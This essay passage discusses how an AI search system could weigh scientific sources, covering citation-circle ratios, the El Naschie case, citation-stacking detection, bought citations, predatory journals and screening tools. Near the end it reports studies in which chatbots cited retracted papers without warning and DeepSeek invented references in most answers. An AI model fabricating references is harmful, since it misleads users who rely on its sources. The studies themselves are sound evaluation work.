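A language model can also attempt the judgements in the last column, and may often get them right. But editors make these judgements in public, where anyone can object, and some disputes, including ones over cold fusion and homeopathy, have reached Wikipedia's arbitration committee. An AI system decides in seconds, and usually the only person who sees its answer is a user who asked because they didn't know the subject.

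A system could reuse some of the decisions editors have already made about sources. Since 2018 they have kept a public list that sorts sources they have often argued about into five categories of reliability. The ratings are neither blanket approvals nor bans, so a system should use them to discount sources rather than filter them out. The list would be little help with T, because an obscure founder's journal is unlikely to be on it.

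## Citation patterns that reveal self-promotion

Wikipedia's editors have never rated most obscure journals, but a search system can still check who cites a theory. Citation databases record which papers cite which others, so the system can estimate what share of a theory's citations come from its proponents and their associates. A high share suggests that the citations are not independent support. It doesn't show that the theory is wrong, because a sound theory that no one else has noticed would also have a high share.

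### Four measures

A founder's citations can be described with four simple ratios:

self-citation share = citations from the founder's own papers ÷ all citations to the founder

circle share = citations from the whole circle, including the founder ÷ all citations to the founder

reciprocity = the smaller of the citation flows between two parties ÷ the larger

donor share = citations from the journal that cites the founder most ÷ all citations to the founder

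Suppose a database lists 240 citations to the founder of Theory T. Eight of the founder's recent papers cite the founder's earlier work 18 times each, for 144 citations. Four recent papers by the founder's associates, who publish only in the founder's journal, also cite it 18 times each, for another 72. The other 24 citations come from other people. The founder's papers also cite the associates 36 times.

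| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-citation share | 144 ÷ 240 | 60% |
| Circle share | 216 ÷ 240 | 90% |
| Reciprocity between founder and associates | 36 ÷ 72 | 0.5 |
| Donor share of the founder's journal | 72 ÷ 240 | 30% |

Counting only self-citations would miss a third of the circle's citations. Reciprocity helps identify associates, but a low value doesn't show that the citations are independent, because devoted followers may cite a founder who never cites them.

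The circle share is the most useful of the four and the hardest to calculate, because someone has to decide who belongs to the circle. *CitePrism* (2026), a tool for checking reference lists, looks for overlaps between the citing and cited papers at the author, team and publication levels. It flags self-citations that seem irrelevant to the paper and leaves an analyst to decide whether anything is wrong.

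A system should read the 24 outside citations, not just count them. Suppose 14 mention T in a list of alternative theories, seven refer to the founder's earlier work on another subject, two criticise T, and one applies T to real data. Only the last three have much bearing on whether T is right, and two of them count against it.

Very poor work can also receive outside citations. In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, McIntosh (2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications from a network that sold authorship of papers. Policy documents had cited 57 of them, clinical guidelines 12, and patents 480. Bixonimania also received an outside citation, from an article in Cureus.

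### The El Naschie case

A libel case in London's High Court produced unusually detailed figures on one editor's citations. Mohamed El Naschie, an engineer by training, founded the physics journal *Chaos, Solitons and Fractals* and edited it for 17 years. Many of his papers explored the idea that a fractal structure of space-time influences particles and physical constants. In November 2008, *Nature* reported that he was about to retire amid criticism that he had filled the journal with his own papers. He sued *Nature*'s publisher and the journalist.

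The judge dismissed the claim in *El Naschie v Macmillan Publishers Ltd* (Sharp, 2012) and found the article substantially true. De Wilde notes in the legal commentary *Case Law* that all three of the publisher's defences succeeded: truth, honest comment and responsible journalism on a matter of public interest.

Sharp said the case did not concern the merits of El Naschie's theories, which she left to scientists. She did consider the quality of the papers, and accepted a physicist's evidence that no reputable peer-reviewed journal would have published the 58 articles El Naschie placed in his own journal in 2008. The journal's next most frequent author that year had nine.

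Between 1993 and 2008, 290 of his 330 articles appeared in the journal he edited. One editor in the court's comparison had published a similar share, about 82%, in his own journal, but that was only 18 of 22 papers. A high share is therefore much stronger evidence of self-promotion when the number of papers is also high.

The court also heard how citations to El Naschie affected the journal's impact factor. A journal's impact factor for 2007 is the number of citations in 2007 to its articles from 2005 and 2006, divided by the number of those articles.

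| Citations counted | Impact factor, 2007 | Impact factor, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.025 | 2.980 |
| Without El Naschie's citations of his own articles in the journal | 2.981 | 2.909 |
| Without any of the journal's citations of his articles | 2.793 | 2.800 |

In 2007, the inflation made up less than 8% of the journal's impact factor. El Naschie's own citations accounted for less than a fifth of that inflation and other authors in the journal accounted for the rest, so a check for self-citation would have missed most of it. The pattern was much clearer in the citations to El Naschie, most of which came from the journal.

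Citations to his papers also rose and fell with his editorship. There were 1,325 in 2009, when the journal was still publishing articles he had accepted, but only 26 in the first third of 2011. If researchers elsewhere had been using the work, a change of editor should have made far less difference.

Sharp concluded that El Naschie's papers "were not the subject of any or any proper peer review at all", though El Naschie maintained that reviewers had assessed them in the normal way. By his own account, the person who sent the papers out for review had no scientific qualifications. One associate said she had reviewed all his papers in the journal over the last three years of his editorship. She was also the journal's second most prolific author in 2008, and 13 of his 58 papers that year cited her work.

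The journal's office sometimes asked for citations as well. It told a team in Bologna that publication depended on adding references to the journal's papers, including some about DNA, which was unrelated to the team's paper. The team eventually added one reference, to a paper in a different journal. If the team had complied, its citations would have come from outside the circle but would not have been independent.

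Elsevier, which published the journal, had already decided to end El Naschie's contract. One of its directors wrote in an internal email that the company had looked at "simple facts": the self-citation, the amount he published in his own journal and the lack of recent papers elsewhere. It had not attempted an external review of his science. An AI system could use the same kinds of facts to discount a journal's support for its editor without deciding whether the editor's theory is true.

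An AI system should discount the journal's papers only from the period when the self-promotion occurred. By the time of the judgment, the journal had new editors, an electronic submission system and a rejection rate above 90%, according to Times Higher Education's *Nature wins libel battle with Egyptian physicist* (2012).

### How CIDRE looks for citation stacking

In citation stacking, one journal cites a partner journal heavily, which inflates the partner's citation figures. Clarivate, the company that publishes impact factors, withholds them from journals with abnormal citation patterns. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that 20 journals lost their impact factors in June 2025 for excessive self-citation or stacking. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists one of those two reasons for each journal. The company told Retraction Watch (2024) that it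 does not presume a motive or accuse the journals of wrongdoing.

Stacking is hard to detect because journals in the same field naturally cite each other a lot. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, designed an algorithm called CIDRE that allows for this. It first estimates how many citations one journal would normally give another. This estimate comes from a null model, a description of what citations would look like if nothing unusual were happening. The model sorts journals into blocks that roughly match research fields, and then calculates:

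expected citations from A to B = (citations A gives × citations B receives × citations from A's block to B's block) ÷ (citations A's block gives × citations B's block receives)

Suppose journal A gives 1,000 citations and journal B receives 500. If they belong to different large blocks, A's block might give 100,000 citations, 20,000 of them to B's block, which receives 50,000 in all. The formula then predicts 2 citations from A to B. But if A and B share a small block that gives and receives 10,000 citations, 8,000 of them internal, it predicts 40. If A actually cited B 45 times, that would be far more than expected in the first case but ordinary in the second.

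CIDRE then tests whether the real number is too high to be a plausible chance result, after correcting for the large number of journal pairs. More than half of A's citations to B must also go to papers from the previous two years, the ones that count towards B's impact factor.

Each journal then gets two scores:

donor score = excessive citations the journal gives to others in the group ÷ all citations it gives

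recipient score = excessive citations the journal receives from others in the group ÷ all citations it receives

CIDRE first puts every journal in the "group". It removes any journal whose scores are both below 0.15, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats this until no more journals qualify for removal. The remaining journals form separate clusters linked by excessive citations, and CIDRE reports the clusters with at least 50 citations between their members. Kojaku and colleagues chose 0.15 because every recipient that Clarivate had suspended for stacking received at least 15% of its citations from its donors.

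CIDRE was tested on 48,821 journals and found 12 of the 22 journal groups that had lost their impact factors, ten of them earlier than the official reports. Standard methods for finding clusters in networks found none of the 22, because they mostly returned ordinary research fields.

CIDRE also found 159 groups of journals that had never been suspended. In 58% of them, more than a fifth of the citations within the group came from a single paper or author. When several journals seem to cite each other heavily, one person can therefore be responsible for many of the citations.

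### A test on open data

Clarivate's data are closed, so outsiders can't repeat its calculations. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) tried to reproduce its decisions with a public database of 1.96 billion citations. Fifteen of the journal pairs that Clarivate had named for stacking in its data for 2018 to 2023 could be matched in the database, and the CIDRE algorithm found none of them.

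CIDRE missed some pairs because the database lacked the donor's reference lists or held too few of the citations. But it also missed two pairs with good data, because their donors were large journals.

| Donor | Recipient | Donor score | Recipient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optik | Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics | 0.057 | 0.83 |
| Environmental Science and Pollution Research | Climate Change Economics | 0.035 | 0.32 |

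Citations from Optik dominated the smaller journal's total but made up only a small part of Optik's outgoing citations. Optik's donor score was therefore below 0.15, so CIDRE removed Optik. Without Optik, the smaller journal's recipient score fell to zero and the group disappeared. Lowering the donor threshold didn't help, because it kept so many large journals that the groups merged. At a threshold of 0.01, the largest group contained 3,056 journals.

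Mohasel Arjomandi then dropped the groups and looked only at the journals receiving citations. This version flags a journal if at least 50 of the citations it receives from other journals are excessive and these make up at least 15% of all the citations it receives. It flagged journals on Clarivate's stacking lists 6 to 14 times as often as other journals, depending on how consistently a journal had to be flagged across repeated runs of the model. Part of this difference is because larger journals are more likely to reach 50 excessive citations. Compared with journals of similar size, listed journals were 5 to 7 times as likely to be flagged.

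The method flagged the journal Granular Computing every year from 2016 to 2020, before Clarivate listed it in 2023. A test on journals listed later was inconclusive because it included only six journals, one of which the method had flagged.

A flag is still weak evidence about any particular journal. In the main run, the method flagged 10 of the 28 journals on the stacking lists and 3.4% of 29,611 journals overall, or about 1,000, so only about 1% of the flagged journals were on those lists. Some of the others may have engaged in stacking that Clarivate missed, but many were probably flagged for innocent reasons, such as a society publishing two companion journals.

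A much simpler rule did almost as well. It flagged any journal that received at least 15% of its citations, and at least 50 citations, from one other journal. This caught 7 of the 28 listed journals while flagging about 3% of all journals. The more complex method caught 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. A system that can't fit a null model to millions of papers could therefore use this rule instead.

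For Theory T, the analysis should start with the citations the founder received. If the associates had published in a huge general journal instead of the founder's journal, their 72 citations would be a negligible part of that journal's output but still 30% of the founder's citations.

### Anomalies with innocent causes

The same audit contained a false alarm. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility lets researchers download records of where species have been found. Each download gets a permanent identifier and a reference list crediting the datasets and classification publications that the records came from. In open citation data, these downloads look like documents that cite papers.

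If Mohasel Arjomandi had counted data downloads as citations, they would have supplied 99.8% of the citations towards the 2020 impact factor of Zootaxa, a journal of animal classification. Its estimated impact factor would have been above 600, about 200 times that of El Naschie's journal. Nobody had manipulated the count, because the downloads were legitimate credits for data. Counting only citations from journals removed the inflation.

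Kojaku and colleagues found other harmless cases. Two crystallography journals cited one paper in a third journal 594 times because it described widely used software that their guidelines required users to cite. A journal devoted to Keats and Shelley cited seven literary journals 119 times in a single annual bibliography, a 42-page paper with 40 pages of references.

Anyone who opened these documents would quickly see the explanation, and a language model could too. A system that finds an unusual citation pattern should therefore read the citing documents before it discounts anything.

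### Bought citations

Self-citation measures count only the citations that authors write to their own work, but authors can also buy citations, as Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*. They invented a researcher who studied fake news, used ChatGPT to write 20 papers under the researcher's name, and uploaded them to three websites. Google Scholar credited the researcher with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, meaning that 19 papers each had at least 19 citations. Woelert (2026), in *Why Citations Are Moribund*, describes a similar demonstration that gave a cat named Larry an h-index of 11.

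At first, all 380 of the invented researcher's citations came from the researcher's own papers, and a self-citation check would have caught this. The team then bought 50 more from a company that sold citations. None of these were self-citations, because they appeared in five papers published under other people's names, four of them in a special issue of a journal mainly about chemistry.

The team also found a real scientist whom 45 papers by other people had each cited exactly 45 times, for 2,025 citations in one year. To detect such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a citation concentration index, or c²-index. It is the largest number n for which n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. They then multiply it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers:

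adjusted c²-index = c²-index × share of citations from papers that cite the scientist at least that many times

In a database of over 200 million papers, only 485 scientists scored 5 or more. No Nobel laureate scored above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals over citations or publishing all scored above 5. The researchers warn that a high score doesn't prove misconduct, since a pioneer may be cited dozens of times in one paper.

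The founder of Theory T has a c²-index of 12, because 12 papers each cite the founder 18 times. Those papers supply 90% of the citations, so the adjusted index is 10.8. The table shows what would happen if the founder bought 240 more citations.

| Citations to the founder | Self-citation share | Circle share | Adjusted c²-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 240 | 60% | 90% | 10.8 |
| With 240 bought citations, 40 in each of six papers | 30% | 45% | 17.1 |
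| With 240 bought citations, one in each of 240 papers | 30% | 45% | 5.4 |

Buying citations halves both shares and makes T look much more widely accepted. If the seller packs the citations into a few papers, the concentration index rises, which makes the purchase detectable. If the seller spreads them out, the index falls along with the shares, but this would take far more papers and probably cost more.

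Reading the citing papers can reveal bought citations that can't be detected from citation counts. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers citing the five authors they found most suspicious. In 18 of them, every reference to the author appeared only in the bibliography. Checking for this requires no expertise in the subject, so a program can do it.

Researchers may also get citations by buying a paper. Businesses called paper mills write fake research papers and sell authorship of them. *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an analysis of 33,159 cancer papers by the statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues. Their software flagged 4,085 as resembling paper-mill products. The flagged papers often cited one another and received up to twice as many citations as the rest. Barnett thinks customers get high citation counts along with the paper. A critic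 noted that the software sometimes flags genuine papers, and Barnett accepted that some of the 4,085 may be real.

Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), apparently about the same analysis, adds that the suspect papers had many citations but few readers. If a repository publishes readership figures, they could help with T. A paper with dozens of citations and hardly any downloads would deserve a closer look.

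Most founders of fringe theories probably don't buy citations, and some cruder ways to inflate citation counts are easy to detect. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* describes a researcher who uploaded ten short documents in two days. In five of them, all 37 references were to the researcher's own work. Excluding self-citations reduced the researcher's h-index from 19 to 13, and also excluding sources with little or no peer review reduced it to 9. A system can repeat this recalculation for any author to see how far the h-index falls.

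### Small new fields

Researchers in a young field also cite mostly one another, so a high circle share could make a promising field look like a self-referential framework. This objection is largely correct for a field's first few years.

CIDRE's null model solves part of the problem because it predicts many citations within a small block. In the earlier example, 45 citations between two journals in the same small field were unremarkable. But a self-referential framework with several journals of its own might also form a block, and the model could then treat its internal citations as normal.

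Changes over time are more informative. As newcomers join a young field, its circle share should fall. Suppose T's circle share fell from 95% to 90% over the past five years, while that of a rival young theory fell from 95% to 50%. T has attracted hardly any outside interest, unlike its rival. A system would still have to check that the new citations were genuine, since buying 240 citations would reduce T's circle share to 45%.

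It also helps to check whether citations fall when the founder loses control of an outlet, though few cases provide as clear a test as El Naschie's. Citations to his papers collapsed after he stopped editing the journal. A young field with several research groups should survive the loss of one editor, because the other groups publish elsewhere.

When a theory is too new for either comparison, a high circle share should only stop a system from treating the citations as independent support, as explained in the section on agreement within a circle. The system shouldn't consider the theory less probable than if it had no citations.

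### When a theory lives on web pages

The founder's preprints and the associates' papers may not appear in any curated citation database. Google Scholar covers much more of the web, but its citation counts are easier to inflate. It credited the invented fake-news researcher with papers that didn't exist, because other papers cited them. It also kept citations from papers that one website had deleted. In the same study, 32% of the papers citing the five suspicious authors were no longer on the sites that had hosted them, so nobody could check them.

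A system can still measure the documents it has retrieved. The simplest approach is to check whom the founder cites. Suppose one of T's preprints has 40 references, 22 to standard physics and 18 to the founder's earlier work. The founder's share is 45% overall, but if all the references that support T's own claims are among those 18, the relevant share is 100%. The judge in the El Naschie case noted that El Naschie's papers often justified key claims only by citing his other papers. A language model would have to match each reference to the claim it supports, which is slower than counting but needs no database.

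Reference lists can also show that documents have a common origin. In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) suspected five accounts on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, of selling citations. Among the 2,988 papers these accounts had uploaded, they found 240 groups of two or more papers with identical reference lists. One author had received 22 of 27 citations from these groups, and another 224 of 436.

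Identical reference lists are a useful signal because independent authors rarely choose the same references, even on the same topic. Erdoğan and colleagues ran the same search on almost 35,000 physics papers and found 309 groups, mostly very small. Many of those were probably accidental, because the physics data left out references to papers outside the collection. The ResearchGate data was also incomplete, with only about a quarter of the references and citations captured. The researchers add that appearing in a group doesn't prove that an author bought anything.

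If all seven preprints had the same reference list, that would suggest they were not separate pieces of research, even if T's founder had pasted the list innocently. Finding the same list in the associates' papers would be evidence that the associates had worked from the founder's files. On ordinary web pages, a system can use links in place of references and check how many of the pages that praise T link only to the founder's site.

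Missing data can make a circle look more independent than it is. Mohasel Arjomandi reproduced Clarivate's self-citation figures to within ten percentage points for 36 of 50 journals whose reference lists were in the open database. For seven journals whose lists were missing, the calculated self-citation share was zero, although Clarivate had penalised all seven for excessive self-citation. If neither the founder's journal nor the repository hosting the founder's papers shares reference lists, a database might include only the 24 outside citations and put the circle share at 0% instead of 90%. A system should therefore check whether the reference lists are available before treating a low share as a sign of independence.

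## What publication in a journal shows

Three of the twelve documents on Theory T appeared in a journal, and readers may assume that experts checked them. How much support publication gives depends on what the journal would have done with a bad paper:

likelihood ratio of acceptance = P(journal accepts the paper, if it is sound) ÷ P(journal accepts the paper, if it is flawed)

A journal that prints everything it receives accepts sound and flawed papers at the same rate, so its acceptance is no evidence that a paper is sound. If a journal accepts half the sound papers it receives and a tenth of the flawed ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 5.

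### What makes a journal predatory

A predatory journal charges authors but provides little or none of the peer review it promises. Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *To help protect research, experts agree on a definition of predatory publishing* puts the number of such journals at about 8,000 and their combined output at more than 400,000 studies a year.

For years researchers couldn't agree on a more exact definition of predatory journals. *Supporting a definition of predatory publishing* (Aromataris and Stern, 2020) discusses a review that found 93 checklists for spotting them, only one of which had both a cut-off score and rigorous evidence behind it.

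In 2019 a group led by Agnes Grudniewicz published a consensus definition of predatory journals in Nature. According to EASE's *Another step towards defining predatory journals* (2019), the group's 43 members included publishers, librarians and policymakers. They answered 28 questions, talked for 12 hours and revised the definition in two more rounds. It covers journals and publishers that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". These typically give false or misleading information, depart from best editorial practice, lack transparency, and request papers aggressively and indiscriminately, though a journal doesn't need to do all four to meet the definition.

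The group left the quality of peer review and the intent to deceive out of its definition of "predatory" because outsiders can't easily or objectively assess either. That makes the definition easier to apply, but an AI system needs information about peer review, and the label is only indirect evidence that nobody reviewed a paper.

The label "predatory" can also miss journals that provide no real check. Suppose the founder of Theory T edits a journal that charges no fees, sends no spam and openly names its editor on its website. The journal might not meet the definition, yet its acceptance of a paper in favour of T would be almost no evidence for T. El Naschie's journal, for example, had a major publisher and an impact factor of about 3.

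### Bohannon's fake cancer paper

In 2013 John Bohannon, a reporter for the journal Science, tested whether journals would reject an obviously bad paper. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) quotes his account of the method. He wrote a program that generated hundreds of versions of a paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of a type of cancer cell, changing only the names of the molecule, lichen and cell. Every version contained the same errors, serious enough that any competent reviewer should have rejected it.

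Bohannon sent the paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors to publish. He chose 167 from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index of journals that volunteers help to vet. Another 121 came from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of suspected predatory publishers, and 16 were on both lists.

By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned. Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) report in *Predatory publishing lists* that about 60% of the 255 decisions showed no sign of peer review. According to *Preserving the Open Access Benefits Pioneered by the Journal of Medical Internet*, only 36 journals sent back reviews that recognised the flaws. That is about a third of the hundred or so journals that seem to have reviewed the paper.

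Of the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted a flawed paper. Even if they accepted every sound paper, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6. With prior odds of 1 to 999, acceptance by one such journal would raise the probability of T from 0.10% to at most 0.16%.

Journals handled the paper very differently, and a well-known publisher did not guarantee a proper review. Journals from Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage accepted the paper. PLOS ONE, which some researchers criticise for low standards, asked about the ethics of the animal experiments and then rejected the paper for its scientific quality.

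Bohannon didn't test subscription journals, so his results can't show that open-access journals are worse. A later analysis of more than 30,000 abstracts, *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area*, found no clear link between open access and the estimated share of false findings. On average, that share was higher in journals with lower impact factors, but this is weak evidence about any one journal. The errors Bohannon planted were also easy to spot. A subtle mistake in a derivation of T would probably get past more reviewers.

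### Sound papers in bad journals

Some good papers appear in journals that skip peer review. *How Frequently Are Articles in Predatory Open Access Journals Cited* (Björk, Kanto-Karvonen and Harviainen, 2020) describes a study in which Oermann and colleagues assessed 358 articles from predatory nursing journals. They rated 171 as poor, 169 as average and 13 as excellent, and judged 5% to be potentially harmful to patients or others. A filter that removed all these journals would therefore lose about as many average or excellent articles as poor ones.

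Björk and colleagues studied whether anyone used such articles. They took 250 articles published in 2014 by journals on a blocklist sold by the company Cabells, and counted their Google Scholar citations about five years later. They compared these counts with those for articles from journals in Scopus, a large curated index.

| Articles from 2014 | Average citations | Share with no citations |
|---|---|---|
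| Journals on Cabells' blocklist | 2.6 | 57% |
| Open-access journals founded as such, in Scopus | 12.4 | 18% |
| All journals in Scopus | 18.1 | 9% |

Ten articles received almost half of the citations to the blocklisted group. The researchers concluded that at least four of the ten had appeared in legitimate journals that Cabells had listed by mistake. One journal had an impact factor of 5.5. Without those four articles, the average fell to 2.1.

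Later evidence from medicine is less reassuring. Watson and Zhang, in *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences*, examined 3,671 articles in 25 journals from one predatory publisher. Journals in Web of Science, another selective index, had cited 31.4% of these articles at least once. The number of citing articles rose from 64 in 2014 to 665 in 2022, partly because there were more predatory articles to cite. The citing articles included 137 systematic reviews, which doctors rely on to summarise the evidence, and seven clinical guidelines.

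Low citation counts don't keep a paper out of an AI answer either, because search systems rank pages largely by relevance.

### Lists that disagree

One shortcut is to look the journal up on a blocklist, which names journals to avoid, or a safelist, which names journals that have passed some check. In *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing*, Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2019) compared two blocklists (an updated version of Beall's list and Cabells' blocklist) and two safelists (the DOAJ and Cabells' safelist).

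Beall's and Cabells' blocklists had only 234 journals in common, which was 16.7% of the 1,404 journals on Beall's list and 2.2% of the 10,671 on Cabells'. The small overlap exaggerates the disagreement, because Beall's list includes many publishers without listing their journals. Of the 473 publishers on Cabells' blocklist, 62.5% were also on Beall's.

Some journals were on a blocklist and a safelist at the same time. Researchers first counted 72, but Cabells then told them that the blocklist they had bought contained errors. In *Correction for Strinzel et al.* (2022), they repeated the analysis and found 61. Cabells had removed 11 of the 37 journals (30%) that were on both its blocklist and the DOAJ, while the blocklist as a whole had shrunk by only about 3%. A conflict between lists is therefore a warning that one of them may be wrong, and a system that finds such a conflict should not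 act on the blocklist alone.

The lists also do little to assess peer review. Strinzel and colleagues sorted the blocklists' 120 criteria by topic and found 45 about business practices, such as marketing and hidden fees, but only 11 about peer review. The safelists seemed to rely on the journals' own descriptions of how they review papers.

Checking more lists may not help much. Kakamad and colleagues reviewed ten lists of predatory journals, which ranged from 24 to 29,020 journals. Most had no clear rules for removing a journal, and six didn't state how often they were updated. Four named Beall's list as their main source. A system that found a journal on all four could be counting Beall's opinion four times, just as it might count the opinion of T's founder again when it counts the associates. The review isn't fully independent, since some of its authors belong to the organisation behind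 one of the ten lists.

### Screening 15,191 journals by machine

Volunteers can examine only a small number of journals a year. *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals* (Zhuang, Liang and Acuna, 2025) describes a program meant to speed this up by flagging journals for closer human review. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*, they trained it on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 that the DOAJ had removed for questionable practices.

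Beadle's interview with Acuña, *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals*, describes three groups of features that the program examined. The first came from a journal's website, such as whether it named an editorial board and whether the board members appeared in databases of researchers. The second came from the website's code, because some companies generate journals with software and reuse the code under a new name after someone exposes the old journal. The third came from publication and citation data. Questionable journals tended to publish unusually many articles, by authors who listed many affiliations and often cited themselves.

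Many websites blocked the program, so the researchers relied mainly on citation data when they screened 15,191 open-access journals. The program flagged 1,437. The researchers estimated that 1,092 of these were questionable and 345 were false alarms, and that the program had missed about 1,780 other questionable journals. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
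|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | 1,092 | about 1,780 | about 2,870 |
| Legitimate | 345 | about 11,970 | about 12,320 |
| Total | 1,437 | 13,754 | 15,191 |

Two standard measures describe this performance. Precision is the share of flagged journals that deserved it, and recall is the share of questionable journals that the program caught:

precision = 1,092 ÷ 1,437 = 76%

recall = 1,092 ÷ (1,092 + 1,780) = 38%

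All these figures are estimates, because nobody has investigated every journal. University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* reports that human experts reviewed only some of the flagged journals.

Acuña told Beadle that the "false positive rate" was about 24%, but this is the share of flags that were wrong. The program flagged only 345 of about 12,320 legitimate journals, or 2.8%. A flag is therefore fairly strong evidence that a journal is questionable. Its likelihood ratio is 38% ÷ 2.8%, or about 14, which raises the probability from 19% to 76%. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence and lowers the probability only to 13%.

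A system that removed every flagged journal would lose 345 legitimate ones and still keep most of the questionable ones. If only 5% of the journals in a collection were questionable and the program performed the same way, its flags would be less reliable, with just 42% correct.

Users can change the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold would catch more questionable journals but produce more false alarms. Acuña wants people to make the final decision, which is practical for a library but not for an AI system that has to answer within seconds. Such a system could discount a paper from a flagged journal and tell the user why.

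Poor English and a crude design may also become less reliable warning signs. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* points out that generative AI can now produce polished journal websites and convincing policy documents.

### Who bears the false alarms

None of the published accounts breaks down the 345 false alarms by country or language, but small journals and journals from poorer countries probably received more than their share. Acuña mentions that a legitimate journal on an obscure topic may have an unimpressive website. A low h-index among a paper's last authors was another warning sign, but honest researchers may have one because they have little funding or few colleagues. Grammatical errors would count against editors who don't write in their first language.

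Cabells' corrections give a little direct evidence, but the 11 journals it had wrongly listed are too few to establish a pattern. They included the Journal of Baltic Science Education and the Global Journal of Medicine and Public Health, but also the Journal of Men's Health.

A journal filter would probably affect mostly researchers from Asia and Africa, since Björk and colleagues cite an estimate that two-thirds of authors in predatory journals come from there. The cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne told Lius, in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, that some researchers can't afford the fees of mainstream journals, so good papers can appear in questionable ones. A filter would remove those papers even when it was right about the journal. Byrne worries more about problem journals that look respectable and belong to reputable publishers, which a filter is less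 likely to catch.

### Whether AI tools notice a retraction

People often disagree about a journal's quality, but its retractions are on public record. Retraction status is therefore an easier way to test whether AI tools use this sort of information at all.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, ten of them among the most cited and five retracted recently. For each paper, they first asked the tool two questions about the topic, giving only the paper's keywords. They then named the paper and asked the tool to summarise it, say whether it was retracted, and explain why. They counted a tool as handling a paper correctly only if all five answers were right.

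| Tool | Papers handled correctly (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools with the lowest scores are the ones designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them use fixed databases that miss later retractions, but they couldn't confirm the cause. The scoring was strict, since calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as a wrong answer.

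In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question, such as which study had found that a certain treatment might help against a brain cancer. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of those answers. Grok 3 relied on a retracted paper 69 times and mentioned the retraction in 32 of those answers.

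DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the low count was not a result of careful sourcing. A test that counted only citations of retracted papers would have ranked it first.

None of the three models mistook any of 20 ordinary papers for a retracted one. Almost all their errors were treating retracted papers as ordinary, which suggests that they often failed to look up a paper's status rather than misread it.

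Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and current ones may do better. Developers could also solve much of the problem by checking each paper against a database of retractions before the model reads it.

Checking for retractions would not help with Theory T, because the founder is unlikely to retract the associates' papers. It also works only after an editor has acted, so for sixteen months it would have found nothing wrong with the Cureus article that cited bixonimania.

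Khan and colleagues changed the journal name attached to a paper and found that the models react to a journal's reputation. A retracted paper keeps the name of the journal that published it, so a model that responds to the name but not to the retraction could give the paper more weight than an unpublished one.

### From the journal to the paper

The figures from Bohannon and from Zhuang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a journal's standing should matter. Suppose legitimate journals accept half of all sound papers and a tenth of flawed ones, while questionable journals accept every sound paper and 62% of flawed ones. The last column shows the probability that a published paper is sound if it had a 50% chance beforehand.

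| What the system knows about the journal | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Probability that the paper is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The program flagged it | 1.8 | 64% |
| The program didn't flag it | 3.4 | 77% |
| It is certainly legitimate | 5 | 83% |

The acceptance rates for legitimate journals are invented, and real ones vary. *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals* (Bauchner and Rivara, 2026) calls peer review "inefficient, biased, and often ineffective", so a likelihood ratio of 5 may be too high. But the table shows why a flag justifies discounting a paper rather than filtering it out, and why an improbable theory remains improbable even after publication in a good journal. With prior odds of 1 to 999, a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the probability of T only from 0.1% to 0.5%.

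The date of publication can matter as much as the journal's name. Björk and colleagues report that an unknown company bought Experimental & Clinical Cardiology, an established Canadian journal, then dropped peer review and charged authors $1,200 per article. The journal kept the name that researchers already trusted, and its output rose from 63 articles in 2013 to more than 1,000 in 2014.

Reviewers also assess a particular paper, not every idea it mentions. If an associate of T's founder published a correct calculation in a leading physics journal and described T in the introduction, the reviewers might have checked only the calculation. A system should find out which claim the paper tested before it treats publication as support for T.

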